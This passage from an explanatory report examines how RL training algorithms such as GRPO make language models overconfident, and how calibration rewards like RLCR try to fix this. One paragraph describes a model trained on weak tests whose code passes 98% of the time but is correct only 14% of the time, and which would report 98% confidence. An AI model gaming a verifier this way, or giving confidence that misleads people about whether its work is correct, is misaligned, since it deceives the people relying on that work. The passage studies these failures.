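When models are trained to state a probability, the training algorithm itself can bias their answers. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict yes-or-no outcomes that depend partly on chance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, so stating the true probability maximizes the average reward. Models trained with GRPO still became extremely overconfident.

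This happened because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, three responses in a group might predict 60%, 70% and 80% for an event with a true probability of 70%. Their rewards are close together if the event happens (−0.51, −0.36 and −0.22) and further apart if it does not (−0.92, −1.20 and −1.61). Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the first set more than twice as much as the second, so the rarer outcome, which punishes overconfidence, has less influence than it should.

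| Prediction | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% (true) | +0.017 | +0.08 |
| 80% | −0.012 | +0.45 |

Without the division, training reinforces only the true probability, but with it, training reinforces 80% most strongly. Once the model predicts 80% more often, the same calculation favours still higher figures, so the predictions keep rising.

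Bereket and Leskovec first tried this on invented questions in 20 categories, each with a hidden rate of "yes" answers. The model learned to give the lowest available probability for every category below 50% and the highest for every one above it. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error below is the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies.

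| Training | Calibration error, invented data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |

Removing only the division by the standard deviation fixed most of the calibration problem without reducing accuracy. Two other algorithms that do not use this step were also well calibrated. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault, because forecasts of 99% and 70% both count as "yes".

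The result does not apply directly to ordinary coding tasks. A fixed program usually gets the same test result every time, and the reward does not depend on a stated probability. Even if a model had to state its confidence in each program, a group of responses would contain different programs with different outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec's derivation assumes one outcome for the whole group, so the bias might be weaker or absent in this case.

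### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to report their uncertainty, in a method called RLCR. They add a calibration score to the reward for a right answer. One such score, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

```
reward  =  outcome  −  ( c − outcome )²
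```

If a program has a 30% chance of passing, a model that reports 90% confidence has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.57 = −0.27. Reporting 30% gives the highest expected reward, 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. In general, a model that reports its true probability p of passing has an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the model gains nothing by writing a program that is sure to fail and reporting 0% confidence.

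The calibration score rewards a model for accurately stating how likely its program is to pass the verifier, which can differ from how likely the program is to be correct. In the earlier calculation for `average_rating`, training on the weak tests with a KL penalty left a model whose programs passed 98% of the time and were correct 14% of the time. With the calibration score, that model would maximise its reward by stating 98% confidence, which would be accurate for the tests but would badly mislead the shop about whether the code was correct.

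A model's confidence is useful to a programmer if it at least separates correct programs from wrong ones that pass the tests. When Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge its own programs, it did this only somewhat better than guessing, so sorting the programs by confidence would leave many of the wrong ones near the top. Confidence was no more useful for false theorems. Petrov and colleagues drew 16 responses per problem from two Qwen models and picked one by its stated confidence. The only noticeable improvement, 6.4 points for the larger model, came from picking the least confident response.

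### Inherited faults and added ones

Models trained with RLVR mostly inherit their weak reasoning from the base model. In the puzzle experiments, reasoning tended to be unclear on the same tasks before and after RLVR, with a rank correlation of 0.62. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that, in arithmetic, RLVR improves behaviour by changing which outputs the model produces, without changing how it represents reasoning errors internally. RLVR can even strengthen an inherited mistake that happens to lead to right answers, such as crossing out the 6s.

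But RLVR also made reasoning less informative on nearly half of the puzzles. The base model's answers had depended more on its reasoning, which the reward then made optional.

Overconfidence has the best-established cause, at least for forecasts. Pre-training tends to make a model's probabilities match its data, and Bereket and Leskovec got good or bad calibration from the same starting model by changing only the training algorithm. A confident tone can have a different source, because a model can pick it up from confident writers. The failure to say "I don't know" probably comes from both the pre-training data and the reward, since people seldom publish an answer just to say they don't have one, and a pass-or-fail reward then makes such replies even rarer.
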